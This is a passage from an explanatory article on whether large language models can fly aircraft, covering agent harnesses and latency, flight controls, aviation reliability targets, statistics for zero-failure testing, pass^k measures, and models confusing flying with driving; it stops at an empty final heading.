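# Can large language models fly aircraft and do other safety-critical work? Reliability and confusion between domains

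## What piloting involves and which parts a language model could do

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. Many current models can also read images and, with suitable software, write programs, operate computers and steer robots. Researchers have started to connect them to drones, simulated cockpits and air traffic control exercises. Flying is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The question is whether a general-purpose model is reliable enough to fly an aircraft or do part of a pilot's work.

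Passing an aviation exam does not show that a language model can fly an aircraft. Human pilots take a written test, but they also have to fly with an examiner before they get a licence. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ability in six language models. The models answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions based on manuals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and on the pilot's operating handbooks for two light aircraft, which give each aircraft type's limits and emergency procedures. They got between 74 and 89 percent of the questions right. The same models also worked through emergencies in a simulated cockpit. They succeeded in 12 to 59 percent of runs, where success meant reaching every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety rule.

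The exam ranking also predicted cockpit performance poorly. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did about as well as deepseek-v4-pro on the questions but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit. Six models are a small sample, and the best performer in the cockpit, GPT-5.6-sol with 73 percent, did not take the exam. Still, the gap is easy to explain, because an exam question describes the problem and lists the right answer with three wrong ones, while in the cockpit the model had to find out what was wrong, operate the right switches in a workable order, and continue until the procedure was complete.

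### How text becomes action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It converts images in a similar way, in small patches. From these numbers the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A paragraph of output takes about a hundred rounds. Because of this randomness, the same model can respond differently to the same emergency, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

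A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to move a switch. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, observations and memory. It gives the model a list of commands, scans the model's output for one of them, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. A language model that acts through tools over many steps and receives the results is called an agent.

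The simulated cockpit of Yuan, Wu and colleagues is a simple example. Its harness offers twelve tools. Four operate the cockpit: they list the aircraft's systems, read the state of a component, set a switch or lever, and end the exercise. The other eight look up weather, regulations and performance data. If the model outputs a command to turn on the fuel pump, the harness turns on the simulated pump. It rejects commands for controls that do not exist, but it carries out dangerous commands. If the model writes that it has turned on the pump without issuing the command, the pump stays off.

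Harnesses for real aircraft are much the same. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server and control loop through which a model commands a drone. The model calls one function for take-off, for example, and another to send the drone to a chosen position. The developers tested 22 models with it, some in simulation and some on real quadcopters, with no code specific to any one model. Results from such a test depend on both the model and the harness, so the same model may do better or worse with different tools or a shorter record of its past actions.

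### Why delay matters

Each pass through this loop takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving meanwhile. Latency is the time between an observation and the action based on it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that take up this time in its drone tests. The drone takes a picture. The harness sends it to the model with the user's instruction (for example, to go to a white car), a description of four permitted actions, and the last five actions. The model returns one action, such as a point in the picture and a distance in metres. An ordinary rule-based controller turns this into a flight command, the drone moves at most three metres, and the loop starts again.

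The four frontier models in these tests had median latencies between 1.4 seconds per step (GPT-5) and 3.5 seconds (Gemini 3.7 Flash). In simulation, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs when the target was in view and stationary, and in 55 percent when it moved, although no target moved faster than 0.3 metres per second. GPT-5, the fastest of the four, did slightly better with moving targets than with stationary ones. On a real drone, where the video and command links add further delay, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the stationary target in all five flights and the moving one in none. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, with a latency of 0.6 seconds, reached the moving target in three flights out of five. Five flights per condition are very few, but the results are consistent with the simulation.

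The faster an aircraft flies, the farther it travels during the delay. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025) worked with the Windracers ULTRA in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*. This uncrewed cargo aircraft weighs up to 510 kilograms and cruises at about 40 metres per second. At that speed, it would travel 56 metres between the picture and the response if the latency were 1.4 seconds, and 140 metres if it were 3.5 seconds. Models that write out their reasoning first take longer because they have to produce those tokens before the command. The small model of Park and colleagues needed 0.44 seconds for 30 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. At that pace, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 15 seconds.

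The tolerable latency depends on the job. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), models in the controller's role had median response times between 0.26 seconds (Llama-3.1-8B) and 1.74 seconds (Claude Sonnet 4.6), roughly the length of a pause in a radio conversation. A pilot who asks about the weather at the destination can wait longer, but two seconds is a long time to wait for a correction when a gust has just tipped the aircraft to one side.

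### The controls, lift and the stall

Many light aircraft have a yoke, a control wheel that the pilot can turn, push or pull. Pushing or pulling it moves the elevator. Turning it moves cables that deflect one aileron up and the other down, as Cook describes in *Flight Controls*. The ailerons are hinged panels at the outer rear edge of each wing. When the pilot turns the yoke to the right, the right wing loses some lift and the left wing gains some, so the aircraft rolls to the right until the pilot centres the yoke. It then stays banked and keeps turning, whereas a car straightens out when the driver centres the steering wheel.

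The elevator, on the tail, pitches the nose up or down. The rudder, a vertical surface on the tail that the pilot moves with pedals, swings the nose left or right. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's *Pilot's Handbook of Aeronautical Knowledge* (2023), explains why a proper turn needs the ailerons, rudder and elevator together. The ailerons bank the aircraft. The rising wing then produces extra drag, which pulls the nose away from the turn, so the pilot adds rudder. A banked aircraft also needs more lift to hold its height, so the pilot pulls back slightly on the yoke. The pilot also controls the throttle, which sets engine power, and the flaps, panels on the rear edge of the wing that add both lift and drag when extended, so that the aircraft can land at a lower speed.

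Another chapter of the handbook, the FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, gives the lift of a wing as

L = C × ½ρV² × S

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the area of the wing and C the lift coefficient. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift. The coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An aircraft that slows down loses lift, and to stay level the pilot has to increase the angle of attack by raising the nose.

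This works only up to a critical angle, between about 16 and 20 degrees depending on the design. Beyond it, the air separates from the upper surface of the wing and lift drops sharply. Pilots call this a stall, and it can happen with the engine running normally. Pulling back on the yoke, which normally takes the aircraft up, makes a stall worse. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, even when the aircraft is already losing height.

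No single speed protects against a stall. In a level turn with 60 degrees of bank, the wings must produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the stall speed rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. A pilot who has learned only the stall speed for straight and level flight can therefore stall well above it. Trained pilots make this mistake. The FAA attributes more than a quarter of fatal accidents in general aviation to the manoeuvring phase of flight, and half of those involve a stall or spin.

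### What an autopilot does without a language model

Conventional autopilots routinely keep these quantities in balance. In the simplest systems that the FAA describes, gyroscopic instruments and a compass drive servos, which are small motors connected to the flight controls. Such a system can hold a heading or an altitude, and the pilot can override or disconnect it.

The principle is closed-loop control, which means repeatedly measuring a system's state and correcting the commands sent to it. Suppose the pilot selects 5,000 feet and the aircraft is at 4,960. A basic altitude controller could compute

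elevator correction = a × (target altitude − measured altitude) − b × climb rate

where engineers choose the constants a and b for the aircraft. The first term raises the nose because the aircraft is 40 feet low. The second reduces the correction as the aircraft starts to climb, so that it does not shoot past 5,000 feet. The computer repeats this sum many times a second with fresh measurements.

The method works badly when the measurements are old. If an aircraft is rolling at 10 degrees per second and the controller is supposed to stop it at 20 degrees of bank, a measurement that is a twentieth of a second old leads to an overshoot of half a degree. If the measurement is two seconds old, the bank reaches 40 degrees before the controller responds, and the correction is likely to come too late on the way back as well. A language model with the latencies above would have great difficulty doing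 this job one command at a time.

An autopilot cannot judge whether its target makes sense, though. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) warns airline crews about mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automatic system is currently set to do. One of its examples is a climb at high altitude in a mode that holds a fixed vertical speed. If the engines have too little spare thrust, the autopilot can maintain the climb only by raising the nose further while the aircraft slows, which brings it closer to a stall. The autopilot would follow a bad instruction from a language model in the same way.

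### Five possible roles

Airline crews already divide the work of flying between two pilots. The FAA defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the path of the aircraft at a given time. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. This pilot also handles tasks unrelated to steering, such as working through checklists, which list the items for setting up the aircraft correctly in each phase of flight or after a malfunction. A language model could in principle take over parts of either job, in at least five arrangements that give it increasing authority over the aircraft.

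**Answering a pilot's questions.** A pilot of a Cessna 172S might ask what speed to hold if the engine fails right after take-off. The model should give the handbook figure, which is 70 knots with the flaps up or 65 with the flaps at 10 degrees. A wrong number does harm only if the pilot acts on it, but in a real emergency the pilot may not have time to check it.

**Running checklists as pilot monitoring.** The model operates the aircraft's systems while a human flies. During an electrical fire, for example, it would switch off the standby battery and later read the warning panel to see whether the fire warning has cleared. Yuan, Wu and colleagues test this role. It consists of separate steps, many of which can tolerate a delay of a few seconds.

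**Choosing waypoints for an autopilot.** A waypoint is a position, usually with an altitude, that the autopilot flies to. If a storm closes the destination airport, for example, the model commands the autopilot to fly to another one. The autopilot keeps the aircraft steady between commands, so the flight need not depend on a constant connection to the model. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* demonstrates this with a 38-minute mission stored on the developers' server. A script started the mission without any model and then lost its connection, but the drone still completed the flight. A badly chosen waypoint is still dangerous, because an autopilot without terrain protection will fly towards it regardless of what is in the way.

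Yuan, Deng and colleagues give the model even less to do. It only extracts places and constraints from the pilot's typed request. Conventional software plans the route and the waypoints, the onboard flight controls follow them, and a safety pilot supervises. They argue that general-purpose models lack the specialised training to plan flights. Other groups, however, already let models choose where a small drone goes. Yuan, Deng and colleagues' own roadmap has five levels. Even at the highest, "LLM-as-Autopilot", the model works through software interfaces and does not move the control surfaces itself.

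**Writing control software.** The model could write a program before the flight, such as a function that compares the measured altitude with the target and moves the elevator. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest version of this, a model trained to translate plain-language commands into code for a simulated drone. The finished program runs at its own speed, so the model's latency no longer matters, and engineers can test it before anyone depends on it. But a plus sign in place of a minus would push the aircraft further from its target on every cycle, and there would be no proven autopilot beneath the program to correct the error.

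**Moving the controls directly.** Here the model is part of the control loop. It might set the yoke 10 percent back and 5 percent left with the throttle at 65 percent, and would have to issue the next command a moment later. Any delay or mistake directly affects the flight path. Drone results are easily mistaken for evidence that a model can do this. Park and colleagues describe the model as the sole decision maker of the drone, but while it selects every move, a rule-based controller flies each one. The drone can also hold its position, as an aeroplane cannot, and does so whenever the model takes an extra step to deliberate.

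Skill in one of these roles may not carry over to another, and training for one role can make a model worse at another. When Park and colleagues trained their small model on examples of drone flying, its success rate with a single drone in simulation rose from 0 to 31 percent. They also had it direct four drones through written orders, with another model flying each drone, and its success rate on that task fell from 33 percent of runs before the training to 3 percent afterwards.

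## How reliable a safety-critical system must be

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A reliability figure applies only to those conditions. For example, a model that runs checklists well in one simulated Cessna may do worse in another aircraft.

Benchmarks for language models usually report average accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed across many tasks. This average does not show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two models each complete 90 percent of emergency checklists. The first fails at random one time in ten, on any checklist. The second completes nine checklists every time and always gets the one for an electrical fire wrong. An operator can avoid giving the second model the fire checklist, but cannot avoid the first model's random failures this way. Peak capability,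 what a model achieves on its best attempt, is even less informative here because a pilot who stalls at 200 feet cannot try again, as a mathematician can after a bad proof.

Reliability also differs from safe failure, which concerns what happens after a system fails. An autopilot that often disconnects with a loud warning is unreliable, but the pilot can take over. It may be safer than an autopilot that rarely fails but, when it does, follows a wrong altitude reading without warning.

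### Severity and permitted probability

Aviation regulators demand more reliability from an aircraft's elevator than from its reading lamps. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
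| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

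The regulation itself only requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the FAA's guidance on what that means, and the agency wants it to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost the same rule. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), EASA requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure, and its guidance sets the same upper limit.

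Separately, designers must show that no single failure would be catastrophic. Under the FAA's guidance, they have to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. A language model could break this rule even if it scored well on tests. If it alone controlled the flight path and nothing could correct it, one bad output could be enough to lose the aircraft.

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident history. When regulators set it, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The target for all systems together was therefore one accident in 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed at most a hundredth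 of that total, or one in a billion hours. A model with wide authority over an aircraft could fail catastrophically in many ways, and each would have to meet this limit.

The limits are looser for small aeroplanes. The FAA's 2011 guidance allows a catastrophic failure probability of one in a million per flight hour in the simplest single-engine types, such as the Cessna 172, and tightens this in steps to one in a billion for commuter aircraft. However, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit even to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

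The same error can fall into different severity classes depending on the model's role. If a model tells the pilot to fly at the wrong speed after an engine failure and the pilot notices, the effect is minor. If the model controls the elevator and holds that speed itself, the aircraft may stall close to the ground.

### What a test without failures proves

A series of tests without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record, set this probability to 5 percent:

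(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms on both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a record without failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

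So a model that passes 219 trials without a failure could still fail in about 1.4 percent of cases, or one in 73. For a rate per hour, n is the number of hours tested. To support a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure.

The rule also applies only if the trials resemble real use. Two hundred runs of the same engine failure in clear weather are weak evidence of how the system would handle a fire at night.

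### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

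Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

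Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from probability theory. Someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another t hours without failing. Giving it even odds of running for a billion more hours therefore requires either observing a billion hours without failure or having other grounds for confidence.

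They found the other grounds for trusting a system too weak. If a company's development method has succeeded in all of its n previous projects, the estimated probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the real world wrongly. For a language model acting as a pilot, nobody has a complete specification of the right response to every situation.

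Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that extremely reliable software exists. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could know this only because very many copies had been in operation. Littlewood and Strigini also saw a case for the aviation target of one failure per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate means about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

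One approach in certification is to do without a failure rate for software. Under the standard for airborne software, developers are asked instead to follow strict methods and document them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although its writers recognise that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were asking for a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

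Defenders of the practice argue that there is no point in demanding a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini replied that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not direct evidence of how often a faulty program fails. The defence is therefore hard to extend to language models, because a short program may well be free of faults, but a model that already fails in a measurable share of tests is not.

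A better reply is that cheaper computing makes more testing possible. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second and does not qualify, but a language model that answers one question per flight hour might. Three billion answers at three seconds each would take one copy 285 years, but a thousand copies could finish in under four months. Someone would still have to supply three billion realistic questions and a way of marking the answers that almost never passes a dangerous one. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about simulation in general in 2011: once testing is cheap, doubts about the test equipment and the marking limit what anyone can claim. They also denied having set a fixed limit for all software, though later writers often supposed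 they had.

The remaining option is to design the larger system so that no complex program needs such a low failure rate. British nuclear regulators took this approach in guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly argued for systems simple enough to analyse mathematically. In an aircraft, the proof of safety would then depend mostly on a small, separate guard that limits what the language model can do.

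### Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

A language model's responses to the same task can vary, so testers need to know how consistently it succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks on which a model succeeds in all of k independent runs. Researchers have since used pass^k with k = 3 for simulated cockpit emergencies.

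For a single task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p,

pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.9, this gives 73 percent for three runs and 12 percent for twenty. For a set of tasks, the formula holds only if p is the same for every task. Otherwise, one has to calculate p^k for each task and average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The model that always completes nine checklists and never the tenth has an average accuracy of 90 percent, and its pass^3 is also 90 percent, not 73.

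Real models lie between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average accuracy, 58 and 57 percent, but their pass^20 scores were 47 and 18 percent. If GPT-6 Astra had succeeded with the same probability on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002 percent, so it evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others rarely or never. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 67 percent, and a pass^20 of 48 percent.

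These pass^20 scores are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure counts as 0.36 of a success when it should count as zero. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average. They also warn that a perfect record does not guarantee future success. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate on that task could still be 14 percent. Extra runs also don't help if the tasks are unrepresentative.

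A pass^k score can also hide changes between versions of a model. If an update improved a model's performance on five tasks but made it fail one it used to complete, the score would still rise. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task. Such failures matter in a cockpit because pilots who have learned what a model does well would not expect it to lose one of those skills after an update.

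Repeated success under identical conditions is only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions from safety engineering: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer service and general assistant tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some tools fail.

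Over those two years, the models' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability score. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was more accurate overall. On the general assistant tasks, however, their confidence scores had become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user could not rely on a low score to catch errors.

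Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from success, so the slow rise does not mean that newer models fail as often as older ones. Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. It equals 1 when a model always succeeds and also when it always fails. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0. The result does show that users still have trouble predicting when models will fail. The evidence is also limited, because the customer service part had only 26 tasks and each benchmark used a single harness.

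The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the rest could still have a high average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes agent failures as mostly harmless and occasionally catastrophic. It adds recoverability to the list for systems that act on the world. For an aircraft, this would include whether a pilot still has enough height and speed to recover after the model makes a mistake.

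### Why copies of a model are poor backups

Aircraft designers often reach very low failure rates by installing several components that do the same job. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the components failing independently. Suppose three programs vote once per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours, but if the errors are related, this could happen as often as about once in 100 hours.

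Separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if programmers don't copy each other's mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, another is therefore more likely to fail on it too.

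Copies of one language model have a more basic problem, since they are the same network with the same learned numbers. Their outputs differ only because of the random choice of tokens and small differences in computation. Suppose a model errs in 1 percent of situations. If the errors are random, a majority vote among three copies cuts the rate to 0.03 percent. If the model has learned a wrong rule that applies in that 1 percent, all three copies follow it and the error rate stays at 1 percent.

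Voting can also make a system less reliable. On a task that a model gets right one time in five, a majority of three copies is right only about one time in ten. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such tasks are common, because GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but they have learned from much of the same text, and the Knight and Leveson experiment gives reason not to assume that their errors are unrelated.

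### Human pilots as a baseline

Human pilots do not meet the standard for equipment. US general aviation, mostly private and training flights, has had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. Airlines do far better, with seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to their trade body, the International Air Transport Association. That is on the order of one per 10 million flight hours.

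The one-in-a-billion limit and accident rates measure different things, so comparing them does not show that equipment must be 10,000 times as reliable as a private pilot. The limit covers a single way of failing, whereas accident rates count accidents from all causes, including weather and mechanical faults, and leave out the many pilot errors that did no harm. A model's failures in a simulator are not equivalent to accidents either, since a failure may be an unfinished checklist rather than a crash. A direct comparison would require pilots to work through the same simulated emergencies under the same scoring.

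There is a good case for using the human record as the standard. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where humans err so often that even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Similarly, a system that flew private aircraft with one fatal accident per million hours would prevent nine in ten of today's fatal accidents, although it would fall far short of the standard for large-aircraft equipment.

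The case is weaker where a model would replace the crew of an airliner. In the FAA's severity classes, a failure counts as minor partly because pilots can easily deal with it, so some minor failures would become serious without them. A wrong rule in a model is also present in every aircraft that uses the model, while one pilot's misunderstanding endangers only that pilot's flights.

The fairest baseline for a model that replaces a pilot is how safely qualified pilots fly today on similar routes, in similar weather and with similar aircraft. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should still apply. If a model only advises, crews that use it should be compared with crews that don't, because even a good model can do harm if pilots stop checking its answers.

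A human baseline also makes testing more manageable. By the rule of three, showing that a system has no more than one fatal accident per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without one, which 100 simulators running day and night could complete in about four months. Showing that it matches the airline record would take 30 million hours, or more than three years on 1,000 simulators. Most of those hours would be uneventful cruise flight, so the result would depend heavily on how often and how realistically the simulators produced the rare emergencies that kill people.

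## What it means to confuse flying with driving

A language model that follows a wrong rule may have taken it from another field where it is right. A model has probably learned from far more text about driving than about flying, so it might treat an aircraft as a kind of car.

Domain confusion is an error caused by applying a rule from one domain in another where it does not hold. A domain is a range of situations in which the same rules work, such as driving on roads. A rule is any regular link between a situation and an action, such as "centre the wheel to stop turning", whether or not the model can put it into words. If a model crashes an aircraft after doing what a driver would have done, this is domain confusion only if the driving rule caused that action, which is hard to establish.

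Transfer is a broader term for how learning in one domain affects performance in another. Negative transfer makes performance worse, and it can happen without domain confusion. The small model that Park and colleagues trained to fly one drone became much worse at directing four, but nobody has shown that it applied a rule for single drones to the group. It may instead have lost some of its ability to write orders.

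There appears to be no documented case or controlled study of a language model flying an aeroplane as if it were a car, so this example illustrates a hypothesis. It is still a good example because some of the rules for the two vehicles are opposites.

### How speed changes a turn

If a car's tyres do not slide, the angle of its front wheels and its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) determine how tight a circle it follows. With wheel angle δ and wheelbase L, the radius is roughly L / tan(δ). A car travelling at speed V therefore turns at a rate of about

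V tan(δ) / L

in radians per second, where one radian is about 57 degrees. If the driver holds the wheel still and speeds up, the car goes round the same circle faster.

An aircraft turns because it banks. Its lift F acts at right angles to the wings, so a bank angle φ tilts the lift to one side. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift balances the weight, and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round. For mass m, gravitational acceleration g and turn rate ω,

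F cos(φ) = mg

F sin(φ) = mVω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

ω = g tan(φ) / V

Here speed is in the denominator, so a faster aircraft changes heading more slowly at the same bank angle. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* gives student pilots the same relation in words. The following figures are for a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned 2 degrees, and for an aircraft banked at 30 degrees.

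| Vehicle | Speed | Turn rate | Radius | Time for a 90-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 m/s | 7.4° per second | 77 m | 12 s |
| Car | 20 m/s | 14.8° per second | 77 m | 6 s |
| Aircraft | 40 m/s | 8.1° per second | 280 m | 11 s |
| Aircraft | 80 m/s | 4.1° per second | 1,130 m | 22 s |

Suppose the speed doubles and the turn rate has to stay the same. The driver halves the wheel angle, to about 1 degree. The pilot has to increase the bank from 30 to 49 degrees, which also raises the stall speed to 24 percent above its value in straight flight. If a model applied the driver's rule and halved the bank to 15 degrees, the aircraft would turn at 1.9 degrees per second, less than a quarter of the intended rate, and could hit the side of a narrow valley.

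### Steering, pedals, throttle and stopping

A car stops turning when the driver centres the wheel, but an aircraft's response to centring the yoke depends on how steeply it is banked. According to the FAA, an aircraft banked at less than about 20 degrees slowly levels itself. Between 20 and 45 degrees it tends to stay banked, and above 45 degrees the bank tends to steepen unless the pilot holds the yoke the other way.

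A pilot ends a turn by turning the yoke in the opposite direction before reaching the new heading. The FAA's rule of thumb is to start early by half the bank angle, so 15 degrees before the heading for a 30-degree bank. A model that followed the driving rule would centre the yoke on reaching the heading. At 40 metres per second and still banked at 30 degrees, the aircraft would turn another 41 degrees in the next five seconds.

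A car's pedals control its speed, while an aircraft's pedals move the rudder. The rudder pedals are linked, so pushing one forward brings the other back. If a model pressed the right pedal to go faster, the nose would swing to the right. The rudder can't replace a steering wheel in flight either, because an aircraft turns by banking so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. Using too much rudder makes the aircraft skid, and the FAA warns that flying with badly coordinated controls can lead to a spin, which is especially dangerous at low altitude.

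On a level road, reducing the throttle only slows a car. In level flight, thrust balances drag, so with less thrust an aircraft has to slow down, descend, or do both. If the pilot keeps raising the nose to hold altitude, the aircraft gets closer to a stall.

A driver who does not understand what is happening can usually stop. The FAA likewise advises pilots who are taxiing, or moving an aircraft on the ground under its own power, to stop and check if they are unsure of their clearance from an object. Once the same aeroplane has taken off, stopping is no longer an option because its wings need moving air to produce lift. A pilot who is unsure can instead circle at a safe speed and height while working out the problem, for as long as the fuel lasts. Many drones can hover, so a rule learned from drones could also be wrong for an aeroplane.

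### Student pilots who steer with the yoke

The FAA says the common comparison between learning to fly and learning to drive is misleading because an aircraft moves in three dimensions and flying requires different motor skills, such as using hands and feet together and sensing changes in speed.

The confusion is most visible during taxiing. Pilots steer on the ground with the rudder pedals and brakes. At normal taxi speeds without wind, the ailerons and elevator have little or no effect on direction, and the FAA tells pilots not to think of them as steering devices. Many beginners turn the yoke anyway. *Dance lessons*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that most people learn to drive first and so tend to treat the yoke as a steering wheel and the rudder pedals as brakes. Godlewski describes the same tendency in *Flying* magazine.

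In *A yoke is not a steering wheel*, Dubois calls this negative transfer. He writes that students can know what the yoke does and still turn it, while the aircraft rolls straight off the taxiway into the grass. He recommends that beginners sit on their hands until the habit is gone. These are instructors' observations, not controlled measurements, but they agree with each other. The error fits the definition of domain confusion well, because students turn the yoke like a steering wheel even though they know better.

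A language model that explains correctly how to end a turn may still give the wrong command in a simulator, so tests should check its commands as well as its explanations. The cause would have to differ from that in people, since a model has no muscle memory, but words and keys in its input that usually go with driving could make a driving command more likely. This makes it plausible that models confuse flying with driving, but human habits are not evidence about language models.

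### The closest documented case

The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, examines 160 recorded attempts from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, although at least two people without special training had solved each game.

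In one of the three common failures, models mistook a new game for a known one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game in which the player had to find key combinations for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. The models adopted another game's rules because of a slight visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing them.

This looks like domain confusion, but the analysis does not fully establish the cause. ARC Prize had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 ran in a mode that encouraged it to describe how it understood the game, which may have prompted it to make comparisons with known games. Nobody tested whether the wrong moves disappeared when a game looked different but kept the same rules.

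The problem may also be shrinking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model forms a useful understanding of unfamiliar game mechanics and keeps notes on objects, positions and rules. That is a reason to test current models on flying an aircraft before assuming that they would confuse it with driving.

### Other explanations for the same mistake

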